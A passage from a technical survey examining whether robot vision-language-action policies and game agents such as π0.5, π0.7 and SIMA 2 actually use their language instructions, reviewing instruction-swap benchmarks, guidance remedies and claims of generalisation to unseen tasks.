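| Compose a new instruction from familiar parts | Success if the robot has the skills to reach the outcome | Success as far as the pretrained model understands the combination and the robot has the skills | The nearest trained behaviour, or only one part of the request |
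| Move the target | The robot follows the target to its new place | The robot follows the target if the model can locate it in the image | The robot reaches for the place where the target was in training |
| Put an example in the context | Little change if the instruction already makes the outcome clear | Better performance, or a new task, without further training | Little or no benefit unless training included such examples |

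## Does the instruction change what the agent does?

Since late 2025, several groups have run instruction-swap tests on current robot policies, mostly in simulation, in which they ask for a different task in a familiar scene. Policies fine-tuned on a small set of demonstrations usually still do the old task. Agents with much broader training appear to respond more to the instruction, but that evidence comes from different tests.

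### What a policy can score without the words

Suppose a scene allows k different tasks and no run completes two of them. Write P(j | i) for the share of runs that complete task j after the instruction for task i. If the policy ignores the instruction, this share is the same number pⱼ for every i. Its average success rate over the k instructions is then

(1/k) Σᵢ P(i | i) = (1/k) Σᵢ pᵢ ≤ 1/k

because the shares can't add up to more than 1. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, use this limit as the chance level for their benchmark. With four possible tasks at the kitchen counter, it is 25%. A robot that picks a task at random reaches 25% on each instruction, whereas one that always picks up the apple scores 100% on "pick up the apple" and zero on the other three. If researchers test only the new instructions, a policy stuck on its old task will therefore score 0%, and even a modest success rate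 is evidence that the words have some effect.

The limit is 100% for a scene with one task, as in most of LIBERO. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds that LIBERO's test tasks reuse the instructions, objects and backgrounds from training and change only the objects' starting positions, by amounts too small to notice.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three policies on the four LIBERO suites, first with the correct instruction and then with none, to measure how much of the score remained.

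| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98% → 83% | 98% → 98% | 98% → 10% | 95% → 85% |
| π0 | 97% → 28% | 99% → 27% | 96% → 3% | 85% → 16% |
| π0.5 | 99% → 68% | 98% → 57% | 98% → 10% | 92% → 72% |

The Goal suite has ten tasks in one scene, so the limit without an instruction is 10%, and no policy did noticeably better. Results on the other suites agree less well with earlier ones. Without an instruction, Grant and colleagues' π0.5 scored 32% on the Object suite, compared with 57% here, so the size of the effect depends on the set-up.

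*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaces every instruction with an ordinary but uninformative command, such as "do something", which avoids giving the model an unfamiliar blank instruction. π0.5 still succeeded in 47% of runs on average, close to the 52% that Fang and colleagues found with no instruction. It again scored about 10% on the Goal suite.

### Rewording the old task

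Some benchmarks change the wording of the instruction but keep the task the same. A policy that ignores the words will pass them, so they don't test whether the agent uses language.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to reword instructions, sometimes drastically, as when a plate became "the flat surface used for holding food". Rewording lowered the success rate by an average of 25 percentage points across ten policies, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of change. Fei and colleagues suspected that the drop was relatively small because the policies made little use of the language, and concluded that models tend to ignore instructions completely.

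Fei and colleagues' own results are hard to reconcile with their claim that policies ignore the instruction "completely". When the words changed, OpenVLA's score fell from 77% to 27% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 97% to 82%, whereas a policy that ignored the words would have lost nothing. They also tested OpenVLA-OFT with the instruction left blank and report that it did about as well as before on the Object suite, as Fang and colleagues later found. Fei and colleagues report a large drop only on the Long suite, but Fang and colleagues measured 85% there and a collapse on Goal. Grant and colleagues also found the collapse on Goal, where we would expect it.

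In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 and also reported findings that seem to conflict. In one example, they replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the arm still made nearly the same movement towards the salad dressing. But they also write that the models are severely sensitive to small changes in phrasing. The two findings can be true of different policies or tasks, but neither describes these models in general. The salad dressing example is also a single illustration, without a success rate over many tasks.

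Scores on reworded instructions have since risen. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91% on the language part of LIBERO-Plus for a policy that also models how the scene will change. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 84% for another recent system without extra training on the benchmark, but cautions that its results do not demonstrate an understanding of all language variations. A policy could score high here either by understanding the new wording or by ignoring it. According to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), LIBERO-PRO's official protocol at least scores reworded instructions and changed tasks separately, with 200 runs per score in each suite.

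### Asking for a different task in the same scene

Fei and colleagues then changed the object named in the instruction. In the Object suite, "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in view, and they made similar changes to other tasks. Success fell nearly to zero. The robot usually fetched the original object, for example taking the soup when the instruction named the butter.

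Hou and Zhao made the test more systematic by adding 59 new tasks to the 40 standard LIBERO tasks. The new tasks use exactly the same starting scenes, and Hou and Zhao first checked in the simulator that each one was physically possible. They ran π0.5 twenty times on every task.

| What the new instruction changed | Tasks | Success rate of π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original tasks) | 40 | 93.8% |
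| The object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| The place to put it | 13 | 0% |
| Which of two identical objects to take | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

Averaged over all 59 new tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 21% of runs. Three other policies succeeded in only 3% to 9%, but that comparison is weaker evidence about language than it seems. The version of π0 that Hou and Zhao used, for instance, was already weak on the original tasks, completing only 48% of them, compared with 94% in Fang and colleagues' tests.

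π0.5 evidently can use the destination in an instruction when its training data required it to. In the original Goal suite, where the destination varies within one scene, it succeeded in 97% of runs. But it failed all 260 runs with a new destination, which took place in scenes where the destination had never varied. Hou and Zhao infer from these failures that π0.5 almost completely ignores descriptions of where to put things, a conclusion that is too broad given the Goal results. Results for new objects were uneven, ranging from 0% to 80% depending on the task.

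A robot can respond to the instruction and still fail, for example by reaching for the right object and dropping it. Fang and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO-CF, which has 50 new tasks in LIBERO scenes, therefore records two things besides success: whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction, which they call *grounding*, and whether the robot completed the scene's original task instead.

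| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The last column is the strongest evidence for the visual shortcut in these benchmarks. The policies competently performed a task nobody had requested, and π0.5 did so in three out of five runs.

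Fang and colleagues also tested the new instruction with the original task's object removed from the scene. The average rate of touching the named object rose from 39% to 64%, and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%. They conclude that the familiar object draws the policy away from the named one. This is plausible, but with one fewer object on the table, a policy that reaches for any remaining object would also hit the right one more often.

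### When a word selects the wrong thing

An instruction can have a large effect on a robot and still fail to direct it. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an experiment that distinguishes between affecting the robot and directing it. A simulated robot had to take either a red object or a blue one, placed one above the other. The instruction identified the target by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour. During training, the word "red" was paired with a downward movement, but in the colour test the red object was at the top.

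| Policy | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T N1.6 followed the position words perfectly but was correct on only 5% of the colour commands. A random choice between the two objects would be correct half the time. A policy that ignored colour words could not score that low on both "red" and "blue". If it took the red object in 5% of runs after "red", it would also take it in 5% of runs after "blue", and so be correct on 95% of the "blue" commands.

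GR00T N1.6 must therefore have responded strongly to the words. According to the paper, "red" triggered the downward reach from training, wherever the red object was. This is close to the purest form of the selection view, in which a word works as a label for a movement. A swap test also has to check whether the new behaviour *matches* the new instruction, because a test that measured only how much the behaviour changed would have rated GR00T N1.6 as excellent at following instructions.

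Being-H0.5, a model from the company BeingBeyond, had a different bias. It mostly took the upper object, which was correct for "top" and "red". But its choices did shift somewhat with the instruction, since it scored above zero on "bottom" and "blue", where always taking the upper object would have scored zero.

π0.5 often stopped before it reached either object. The paper suggests that the word and the picture called for opposite movements, which cancelled out. This remains a guess. π0.5's flow matching, like Octo's diffusion head, can represent two alternatives without averaging them, so a conflict between up and down need not result in standing still.

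The paper attributes the wider weakness of such models to small pretrained networks and low-resolution camera images. Reducing one model's input to a single image of 224 by 224 pixels lowered its score on a test of locating objects from 29.5 to 7.5. Low resolution may well explain some mistakes in cluttered scenes, but it explains less convincingly why a model would mix up a red object and a blue one, particularly when the errors follow the movements in the training data so closely.

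### Agents with broader training

The SIMA agent, by contrast, must be getting something from its instructions, because a version that Abi Raad and colleagues trained and tested without language performed poorly compared with the ordinary agent. When an agent does succeed without instructions, as with the image-only policies that Lian and colleagues trained, that is weaker evidence that the ordinary agent ignores its instructions.

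The difference probably comes from the scenes. SIMA's games can have hundreds of objects in view and many possible interactions, and players did different things in similar places. This makes it hard to predict from the screen what a player will do next, much as in LIBERO's Goal suite. The experiment shows that language affects what SIMA does, but not whether the instruction works as a goal, a prompt or a selector, since an agent without language would do poorly on any of the three views.

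Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on two real-robot tasks, "Reverse Bussing" and "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", in which the instruction is the opposite of what the training demonstrations show. A policy that ignores the instruction and repeats the usual behaviour fails these tasks, so its score is close to zero, as with the new tasks in LangGap. The reversed tasks therefore test instruction-following much better than ordinary table-clearing does.

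Results on unusual requests are harder to interpret when π0.7 also receives subgoal images, because the image generator may have worked out what the request meant. To judge how the instruction affects the policy itself, we need the runs without images.

### Does narrow fine-tuning explain the difference?

The poor results come mainly from policies fine-tuned on small datasets. Going by Hou and Zhao's figures, the 40 standard LIBERO tasks have fewer than 2,000 demonstrations in total, a tiny amount compared with π0's original training data. Fang and colleagues also found the failures on a real robot arm, so they are not just an artefact of simulation.

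In one experiment, researchers built scenes with three possible tasks each and fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each of the others. When three identical cups stood in a row and the middle one was the target in the 20 demonstrations, the robot touched the correct cup in only 20% of runs for "left" and 30% for "right". It also made mistakes with soft drink cans that differed only in their labels, even though they all required the same grasp.

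One scene supports the idea that fine-tuning suppresses an ability the robot already has. The fine-tuning data included neither a cube nor a basketball, yet π0.5 handled the cube successfully in 50% of runs and the basketball in 60%, presumably because of its earlier training. In four of its five failures with the cube, it reached for the object from the fine-tuning task. The policy seems to have been able to recognize and pick up a cube, but it sometimes repeated the behavior from its 20 fine-tuning demonstrations instead.

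Broad training is unlikely to explain the whole gap, however. Hou and Zhao cite an audit of robot datasets which found that fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique, so a large dataset can still have little variety in its language. Ai and colleagues say that earlier VLAs often struggled to carry out all the instructions they were trained on without further fine-tuning. SIMA and π0.7 also differ from the LIBERO policies in size, training data, tasks and the information they receive, and any of these could account for some of the gap.

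### More tasks per scene

Fang and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, training on several tasks per scene, with four of their real-robot tasks. They added zero, one or two demonstrations of each task to the 20 demonstrations of the familiar task. In 40 trials, ten per task, successes rose from 3 with no added demonstrations to 8 with one and 22 with two. Two demonstrations are very little data, which suggests that the policy already had most of the skill it needed.

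Hou and Zhao had much less success in simulation. They fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations of their new tasks in several combinations:

| Training tasks | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new task | that task | 4% | 90% |
| 5 new and 1 original | the 5 new tasks | 0% | 28% |
| 5 new and 40 original | the same 5 | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | the 16 new tasks | 26% | 6% |
| 16 new and 40 original | the same 16 | 26% | 28% |

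The first row can't show whether the policy uses language, because a policy with one task can ignore its instruction. The other rows give success rates on tasks the policy had just trained on, with about 150 demonstrations per task in the larger sets. Hou and Zhao take these discouraging results as a sign of a fundamental difficulty with diverse instructions, but a policy that gets 6% on its own training tasks may simply have trained badly. Hou and Zhao used one consumer graphics card, small batches and a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so a larger training run could turn out differently.

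Recording new demonstrations for every scene is slow. *CAST* (2025), by Catherine Glossop and colleagues, instead adds *counterfactual labels* to existing data, which are instructions for things the robot could have done at a given moment but didn't, paired with suitable actions. The policy then trains on the same view with more than one instruction, which raises the limit on how much the instruction can affect the action. Relabelling the original action with different words would not be enough, because the policy would learn that several sentences lead to the same movement.

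### Strengthening the instruction when the robot runs

Fang and colleagues also propose a remedy that leaves the trained policy as it is. *Counterfactual Action Guidance* (CAG) applies the classifier-free guidance of SIMA 1 and STEVE-1 to finished movements:

a = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without)

Here ω equals 1 + λ in the earlier notation, so setting it to 1 gives the ordinary policy.

Suppose that without an instruction, the robot at the counter would move its gripper 4 cm to the left, towards the apple. With the instruction "Open the drawer", it would move only 1 cm to the left. The instruction shifts the movement 3 cm to the right, which is too little to change its direction. Multiplying this shift by ω = 1.5 gives −4 + 1.5 × 3 = 0.5, so the gripper would move 0.5 cm to the right. With ω = 3, it would move 5 cm to the right. Fang and colleagues used ω = 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and ω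 = 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relied more heavily on the scene. They found that movements became inaccurate when ω was too large.

The movement without an instruction can come from the same policy with its instruction left out, or from a separate copy fine-tuned without language. The separate copy worked better in simulation. For π0.5 on LIBERO-CF, it raised how often the robot touched the named object from 31% to 46%, and how often it succeeded from 13% to 22%. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%, which we might expect if its instruction had little effect to amplify.

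Guidance was better at stopping the wrong behaviour than at producing the right one. The share of runs in which π0.5 completed the original task fell by 25 percentage points, but success on the new task rose by only 8.5 points. On the real robot, the average gain in success was larger, at 17 points. Guidance also worked well with extra data. In the experiment with zero, one or two added demonstrations, it raised the number of successes out of 40 from 3 to 8, from 8 to 20 and from 22 to 30, respectively. Guidance requires a second network in memory and increases the time per action chunk from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

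Removing the instruction at random during training, the usual way to prepare a policy for guidance, can make the policy worse at following instructions. When Fang and colleagues did this while fine-tuning π0.5, its rate of touching the named object in one suite fell from 39% to under 10%. When each scene has only one task, the examples without an instruction give the policy extra practice at acting without one.

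### Changing how the policy learns

Other remedies separate what the scene suggests from what the instruction adds. Bayes' rule splits a policy into two factors: how likely people are to take an action in the scene, and how well that action fits the instruction. Xu and colleagues structure their policy this way, and Lian and colleagues use a related decomposition. Training the factors separately makes it easier to notice when the second is useless, even if the first predicts actions well.

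The split adds no information, so if every recording in a scene has the same instruction, the second factor has to be learned from other scenes or come from the pretrained model. *APT* has the same limit, although its pretrained action network may keep the policy from settling into the shortcut by giving it a better starting point.

The choice of benchmark matters for judging all these methods. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that its two techniques together raised π0's average LIBERO score under the command "do something" from 26% to 65%, and its score on the Object suite from 43% to 93%. Since "do something" doesn't identify a task, the policy must have become better at inferring the task from the scene, not at following the instruction. This is useful if the user wants the usual task and harmful otherwise. On the Goal suite, where the scene doesn't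 reveal the task, the score stayed below 10%.

### An experiment that could settle it

The open question is whether narrow fine-tuning destroys an ability to follow instructions or whether that ability was weak all along. To answer it, researchers would need to run the same test on one policy before and after fine-tuning:

1. Take a policy with broad real-robot training and build scenes that allow at least two tasks it can already do.
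2. Give each instruction in each scene, without subgoal images or text from a second model, and record which task the robot attempts.
3. Vary colour and position independently, so that no word always goes with the same movement.
4. Fine-tune one copy on a single task per scene and another on an even mix of tasks, with the same number of demonstrations.
5. Repeat the test on both copies.

If the original policy and the evenly trained copy attempt the requested task, but the copy trained on one task per scene still does that task, the fine-tuning data is the cause. If the original policy already does what is usual in the scene, broad training has not solved the problem. If even the evenly trained copy fails on the tasks it has practised, the cause must be the network or the training method. Ten runs per instruction would be too few, because a policy that chooses between two tasks by coin toss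 gets at least eight right about 5% of the time.

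## How well do agents follow instructions they were not trained on?

π0.7's developers tested it on tasks it had not trained on, or had trained on only with a different robot. Ai and colleagues put its success rate on these tasks at 60% to 80%. On familiar tasks it is often above 90%, so the failure rate at least doubles on new ones. But "new" can mean anything from an unusual word for an apple to a motion the arm has never made, and an agent may handle one well and the other badly.

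### Five kinds of novelty

Suppose a robot has trained at one kitchen counter on three instructions: "pick up the apple", "pick up the cup" and "put the apple in the drawer". A later request can be new to it in at least five ways.

| What is new | Example | What the training data lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "grab the fruit" | this phrase, though the robot has practised the task |
| Object or concept | "pick up the mango" | any robot recording of a mango |
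| Combination | "put the cup in the drawer" | this object with this action, though it has each separately |
| Environment | "pick up the apple" in a stranger's kitchen | this room, with its furniture and lighting |
| Movement | "peel the apple" | any demonstration of the motion |

Under the selection view, success on a new movement is hardest to explain, because there is no stored behaviour to select. Success with new words and objects is much easier to explain. If a pretrained model recognises a mango, the robot can reuse the grasp it learned with an apple. New combinations fall in between, because success on them rules out one stored routine per sentence, but the robot could still be selecting the movement and the object separately.

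Most experiments mix several kinds of novelty. If a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen fails to wipe up a spill with an unfamiliar cloth, we can't tell whether the room, the cloth or the wiping was the problem.

### Results up to 2025

In 2022 Brohan and colleagues tested RT-1 on 21 held-out instructions, which were new combinations of what it had seen in training. It succeeded in 76% of trials, compared with 97% on instructions it had trained on. It did worse with new backgrounds, including unfamiliar kitchens and a patterned tablecloth, succeeding in 59% of trials.

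The RT-2 tests concentrated on new concepts. The robot had to move objects to symbols, to answers it had to work out, and to pictures of people, none of which had been targets in the robot data. The larger version of RT-2 succeeded in 60% of these trials, compared with 17% for RT-1. The larger RT-2 succeeded in 82% of trials with symbols, 53% with people and 46% with reasoning. Both models had learned their movements from the same demonstrations, so most of the difference must come from recognising the target. This fits Brohan and colleagues' statement that web training added no new motions.

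OpenVLA's developers added tests of what they call language grounding, in which the scene contains several objects and the instruction specifies which one the robot should handle. Across 29 tasks of various kinds, OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter relative of RT-2. RT-2-X still did better on objects and concepts missing from the robot data. The developers attribute this to RT-2-X's more extensive training on web data, which continued alongside its robot training.

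π0 is less informative about novelty, because its developers mostly tested it on tasks from its training data or fine-tuned it for new ones. With π0.5, in 2025, they turned to new environments. They varied the number of homes in the training data and tested the robot in homes it had never been in. Performance rose with the number of training homes, and at about a hundred it was close to that of a model trained in the test homes themselves. The tasks were familiar household chores, so the experiment shows that enough variety can make a new room nearly as easy as a known one. It doesn't show that the same would happen with new chores.

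### Working out what the instruction refers to

In a more recent experiment, Ai and colleagues gave a robot running π0.7 two sets of instructions for rearranging objects. The sets differed in how they identified the objects but required roughly the same work from the arm. The standard set resembled the language of the training data, such as "pick up the spoon" and "put the spoon to the left of the fork". The complex set referred to objects indirectly, as in "pick up the fruit on the largest plate".

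π0.7 and its two predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6, all succeeded on the standard instructions. On the complex ones π0.7 did considerably better than the others, and it improved again when an image generator supplied subgoal images. Since the older models could handle the standard commands, they evidently had the basic movements. What they lacked was probably a way to get from the description to the object.

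The complex set mixes two problems. To find "the object I would use to eat soup", a model needs to know what spoons are for, but it can find the largest plate by comparing the plates in view. A robot could improve at one and not the other, and a combined result would not show the difference. When π0.7 is given subgoal images, the image generator may solve either problem for it.

SIMA 2 can do some of this work within one network. *SIMA 2* describes a run in which the user asked for "the house colored like a ripe tomato". The agent first wrote that this meant the red house down the street and then walked there. This is one chosen example with no success rate, but the written step serves the same purpose as RT-2's plans.

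Knowledge of the world is not enough to control a body, however. The SIMA team gave the game tasks to ordinary Gemini models that had not been trained on gameplay. Across ten training environments, Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of its attempts and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, despite the team's considerable work on the prompts. The models' training surely covered what a campfire is, but they couldn't reliably produce the key presses to move a character to one.

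Training on gameplay gave SIMA 2 this control, but it lost some knowledge in the process. After all its training, the agent scored about 8% lower in relative terms than the original Gemini Flash-Lite on a coding benchmark, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on hard science questions. *SIMA 2* calls the loss minor. The 20% drop in science is larger than "minor" suggests, but the agent clearly kept most of what the pretrained model could do. It needs that knowledge when an instruction contains a concept from outside the gameplay data.

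INT-ACT, a 2025 benchmark of 50 simulated robot tasks, found a similar gap between understanding and control. It scores whether a policy reaches for the right object separately from whether it completes the task. In unfamiliar situations, policies built on pretrained models often reached for the right object but then failed to grasp or place it. In LIBERO-CF, by contrast, policies usually reached for the wrong object, probably because they had trained heavily on a different task in the same scene. When the scene has no such familiar task, a new object mainly tests recognition and motor skill.

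### Unfamiliar rooms and games

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. Each of the 14 scenarios had a sequence of three to six instructions that led to an overall result. The robot had to tidy and rearrange things, use the furniture and clean up spills. π0.7 had a high success rate and clearly outperformed π0.5 and π0.6.

The success rate here is the share of individual instructions that the robot followed, so a robot that carried out five of the six steps in every sequence would score 83% without completing a single sequence. If failures are independent, a robot that follows each instruction 90% of the time would complete only 53% of six-step sequences.

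The rooms were new, but it is less clear how new the instructions were. Ai and colleagues say that the breadth of their training data makes this hard to measure, so they wrote the deliberately odd instructions about soup and plates. The experiment is therefore best read as a test of new environments. The rooms were also cluttered and allowed many different tasks, so the visual shortcut would have helped little.

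Games allow more drastic changes to the environment. SIMA 2's ordinary tests begin from saved game positions that were not in its training data, but the menus, maps and items are familiar, so the team also left whole games out of training. These included Minecraft and ASKA, the Viking game in which SIMA 2 later practised by itself. For Minecraft, the team used 50 tasks from a benchmark called MineDojo. The tasks involve fighting, gathering materials and crafting, and each has 15 starting configurations.

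In both ASKA and MineDojo, SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points above SIMA 1's. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little beyond opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. In MineDojo, it completed only two types of task, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. *SIMA 2* reports that the new agent completed tasks in 26 of the 50 MineDojo categories.

That last figure is easy to mistake for a success rate of 52%. It appears to count a category as soon as the agent has completed it at least once. With 15 attempts, an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time still has a 54% chance of at least one success:

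1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

The count shows that SIMA 2 has a much greater range than SIMA 1, but not how reliably it does any of the 26.

The SIMA team also compared SIMA 2 with people who played video games but had never played these two. The team gave them written instructions on the controls and basic rules, and counted only first attempts because players were no longer novices after two or three tasks. These players succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 MineDojo tasks and 32% of the time on 25 ASKA tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching that of someone playing the games for the first time.

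They also warn against reading too much into the comparison, because people were more likely to run out of time, whereas the agents explored poorly. A person who knows what to do but is too slow at the controls scores zero, the same as an agent that goes the wrong way.

The two games also differ in how new they were to the agent. The web has a great deal of material about Minecraft, and the SIMA team chose the game partly to see whether SIMA 2 could use what Gemini had already learned about it. The human novices had no such background. ASKA came out in an early version in June 2024, so Gemini had much less chance to learn about it. The ASKA results are therefore better evidence for claims about unfamiliar worlds.

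In one ASKA run, SIMA 2 was told to find a campfire. It looked around, spotted a possible campfire in the distance, walked over and said it had found it. SIMA 1 had seen campfires in other games but still struggled to recognise one in ASKA's graphics. SIMA 2 also read the text on buttons to use menus it had never seen.

The team tried two more settings without measuring success rates. In The Gunk, a game about cleaning up a planet with a suction device, a person gave SIMA 2 instructions through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the story. The agent had no training with the device, but it read the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold" and inferred that it should hold down the mouse button. In photorealistic scenes generated by Genie 3, SIMA 2 could walk to places the user named.

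An agent in a new game has an advantage over a robot in a new kitchen because its possible actions are still the same 96 keys, mouse clicks and mouse movements, and most games use them in similar ways. A new game therefore brings new sights and rules more often than new movements. SIMA 2 was weak at tasks that need precise timing, such as hunting a deer that may bolt, even in games it had trained on.

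### New combinations of familiar skills

π0.7 can do some short tasks for which its developers collected no robot data. In Ai and colleagues' tests it pressed down the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, wiped a ruler and a pair of headphones with a cloth, and spun a desk fan and a set of gears. It did about as well with language alone as with generated subgoal images. That makes these tests better evidence about the instruction than those in which the pictures raised the score.

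Wiping the headphones is the clearest case of a new combination. π0.7's training included commands such as "wipe the counter", so it had to apply a motion from training to an object of a different shape. Spinning a fan is harder to classify because it might require a new movement, or it might be close to a push the robot had made many times on something else.

Ai and colleagues also tested where this ability comes from. They trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of its data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random fifth. The version without the varied data did much worse on all the short tasks they compared. Both versions had the same amount of data, so quantity can't explain the difference.

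This result has two plausible explanations. Practice on many tasks may teach a policy to separate actions from objects, which would help it with any new combination of them. But the most varied fifth of the data is also the most likely to contain odd recordings that happen to resemble the test tasks, such as somebody spinning a wheel. Removing that fifth would then hurt the policy because it lost those particular examples. Distinguishing between the explanations would require removing only the close matches while keeping the variety.

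Agents can be much less reliable on new combinations after narrow fine-tuning, as π0.5's failures with Hou and Zhao's new destinations and *APT*'s two-task prompts show. Even π0.7, which handled some instructions that reverse its training tasks, needed generated pictures to move food from the microwave to the fridge. A policy may have learned every part of a task and still fail to combine them, particularly when a well-practised alternative is available.

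### The sweet potato and the air fryer

The most disputed example of a new combination is a robot trying to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which Physical Intelligence had not collected demonstrations. Given only the command "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", π0.7 made what Ai and colleagues describe as a reasonable attempt. After a few false starts, it did only part of the job.

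They then had a person coach it. The person watched the robot and gave one short instruction at a time:

1. Grasp the handle of the air fryer with the left hand.
2. Open the air fryer with the left hand.
3. Pick up the sweet potato with the right hand.
4. Put the sweet potato into the air fryer.
5. Close the air fryer.

The robot did the task much better with this coaching. Ai and colleagues scored it out of four, with one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. They also coached the robot to empty an air fryer and to toast a bagel. The bagel task has seven scored steps, including turning the toaster's knob and fetching a plate from a cupboard. Subgoal images improved the results further. The team later used the coaching sessions to train a second network to give the instructions itself.

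With coaching, the experiment tests whether the robot can follow a series of short instructions, each of which may combine a familiar action with an unfamiliar object. The person decides what has to happen and in what order, and can wait for one step to finish before asking for the next, so the robot doesn't need to infer that an air fryer has to be open before food can go in. The robot failed when it was given only the bare command and had to work out the sequence as well.

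Good coaching was not enough, though, because π0.5 and π0.6 also received step-by-step instructions and did very poorly. π0.7 must have been better at carrying out the steps, whether because of its language understanding, motor skills or data.

Ai and colleagues searched at length for where the model had learned about air fryers. They found two episodes from a home in their own data and some recordings in DROID, a public dataset made with a different robot arm, the Franka. They describe the home episodes as a robot closing an air fryer. One has the label "push the frying basket into the airfryer", which fits that description. The other label is about putting the basket on the left side of the counter, which sounds more like taking the fryer apart than closing it.

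They say these episodes look quite different from what the robot did in the experiment, and they compare the result to a language model that combines pieces of text from the web. The Decoder looked at the DROID clip and disagreed. In the clip, the Franka arm opens an air fryer's drawer and places a bottle inside, which the outlet considers very close in structure to loading a sweet potato. It compares this to data contamination in language models, where test questions appear in the training text.

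The dispute becomes easier to judge if we match the coached steps with the examples people have found.

| Step | Closest known example |
|---|---|
| Open the air fryer | The Franka arm opens an air fryer's drawer |
| Pick up the sweet potato | Ordinary pick-up tasks with other objects |
| Put it into the air fryer | The Franka arm puts a bottle into the drawer |
| Close the air fryer | A robot in a home pushes the basket into an air fryer |

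Every step has a precedent, but strict recall, where the robot replays a stored movement, is still an unlikely explanation. The Franka is a single arm of a different build, so π0.7's two-armed mobile robot would not have loaded anything by copying its joint movements. The policy had to adapt the action to another body, another object and another kitchen.

The stronger claim, that π0.7 worked out how to use an unfamiliar appliance from unrelated skills, doesn't fit the evidence either. The DROID clip shows someone opening the drawer and then putting something in, and the coach supplied the order of the steps. The fairest description is that π0.7 transferred several short actions from similar examples, one instruction at a time. On the selection view, we could call this choosing among learned behaviours, as long as a "behaviour" is general enough to cover handling both a bottle and a sweet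 potato.

Ai and colleagues accept that the model may be "remixing" skills from elsewhere in its data. They answer that remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation, and that it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is new or a mixture of old ones. That is a good answer for an owner who wants to cook a sweet potato, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to predict what the robot will do next. If π0.7 succeeds because its data contains a near match for most kitchen tasks, its scores of 60% to 80% won't carry over to a workshop or laboratory, where near matches are rare.

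### Movements the robot has not practised

The best test of new movements used a familiar instruction on a different robot. Physical Intelligence had taught π0.7 to fold shirts with a pair of light arms on a table. Ai and colleagues then asked it to fold shirts with two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and heavier and were mounted at the sides of the table. They had no laundry data from these arms.

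With subgoal images, π0.7 folded the shirt successfully in 80% of trials. For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, tried the same thing by remote control. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms before, and none could warm up. Their success rate was 80.6%, and they completed 91% of the task on average, compared with 86% for π0.7. (Ai and colleagues count 30 human trials, which could give 80.0% or 83.3% but not 80.6%, so one of the figures must be slightly off.)

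The robot also changed its technique. Operators of the light arms usually tilt the gripper to hold the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 grasped the cloth from directly above, which suits those arms' position better. In a shirt-bagging task, the data came from a two-armed robot that held the bag open with one arm. On a single UR5e arm, π0.7 reached in from above with the shirt.

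These results count against the idea that the policy stores one fixed movement for each task, but they don't show that it produced a movement unlike any in its training. π0.7 had trained on the UR5e arms with other tasks, such as putting a pouch into a backpack and stacking food containers, and grasping from above may be its normal way of picking things up with them. It could then have combined the stages of folding learned on the other robot with a grasp learned on the UR5e. That combination would still be new and impressive, and it would explain why the grasp looked new for laundry.

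The human comparison is also limited because the operators were controlling arms that Ai and colleagues describe as hard to operate remotely. π0.7 matched them, which shows that it transferred the skill as well as they did on a first attempt, but not that it folds shirts as well as a person would by hand.

None of the other results clearly involves a movement unlike any in the training data. Peeling vegetables and making espresso look difficult, but π0.7 had trained on both.

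### What would settle whether a task was new

Developers usually call a task unseen when they didn't set out to collect data for it. Ai and colleagues concede that with a dataset as large as theirs, they can't be sure which tasks are new in any stronger sense, because a similar task may appear under another label or as an incidental part of another job. As a precaution, they left all recordings of earlier models' generalisation tests out of training. But they began searching the training data for air fryers after the experiment, and the search relied on people finding the right clips.

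A proper audit could begin before the robot is tested:

1. Write down the parts of each test task: the action, the object, the place, the order of the steps, the room and the robot.
2. Search all the training data for each part and for pairs of parts. The search has to cover images and movements as well as labels, because a clip of an air fryer may have a label that mentions only a bottle.
3. Include the human videos and public datasets. Ai and colleagues say that appliances like those in their tests appeared in both.
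4. Publish the closest matches and sort the test tasks by how close those matches are.
5. Report success separately for each group.

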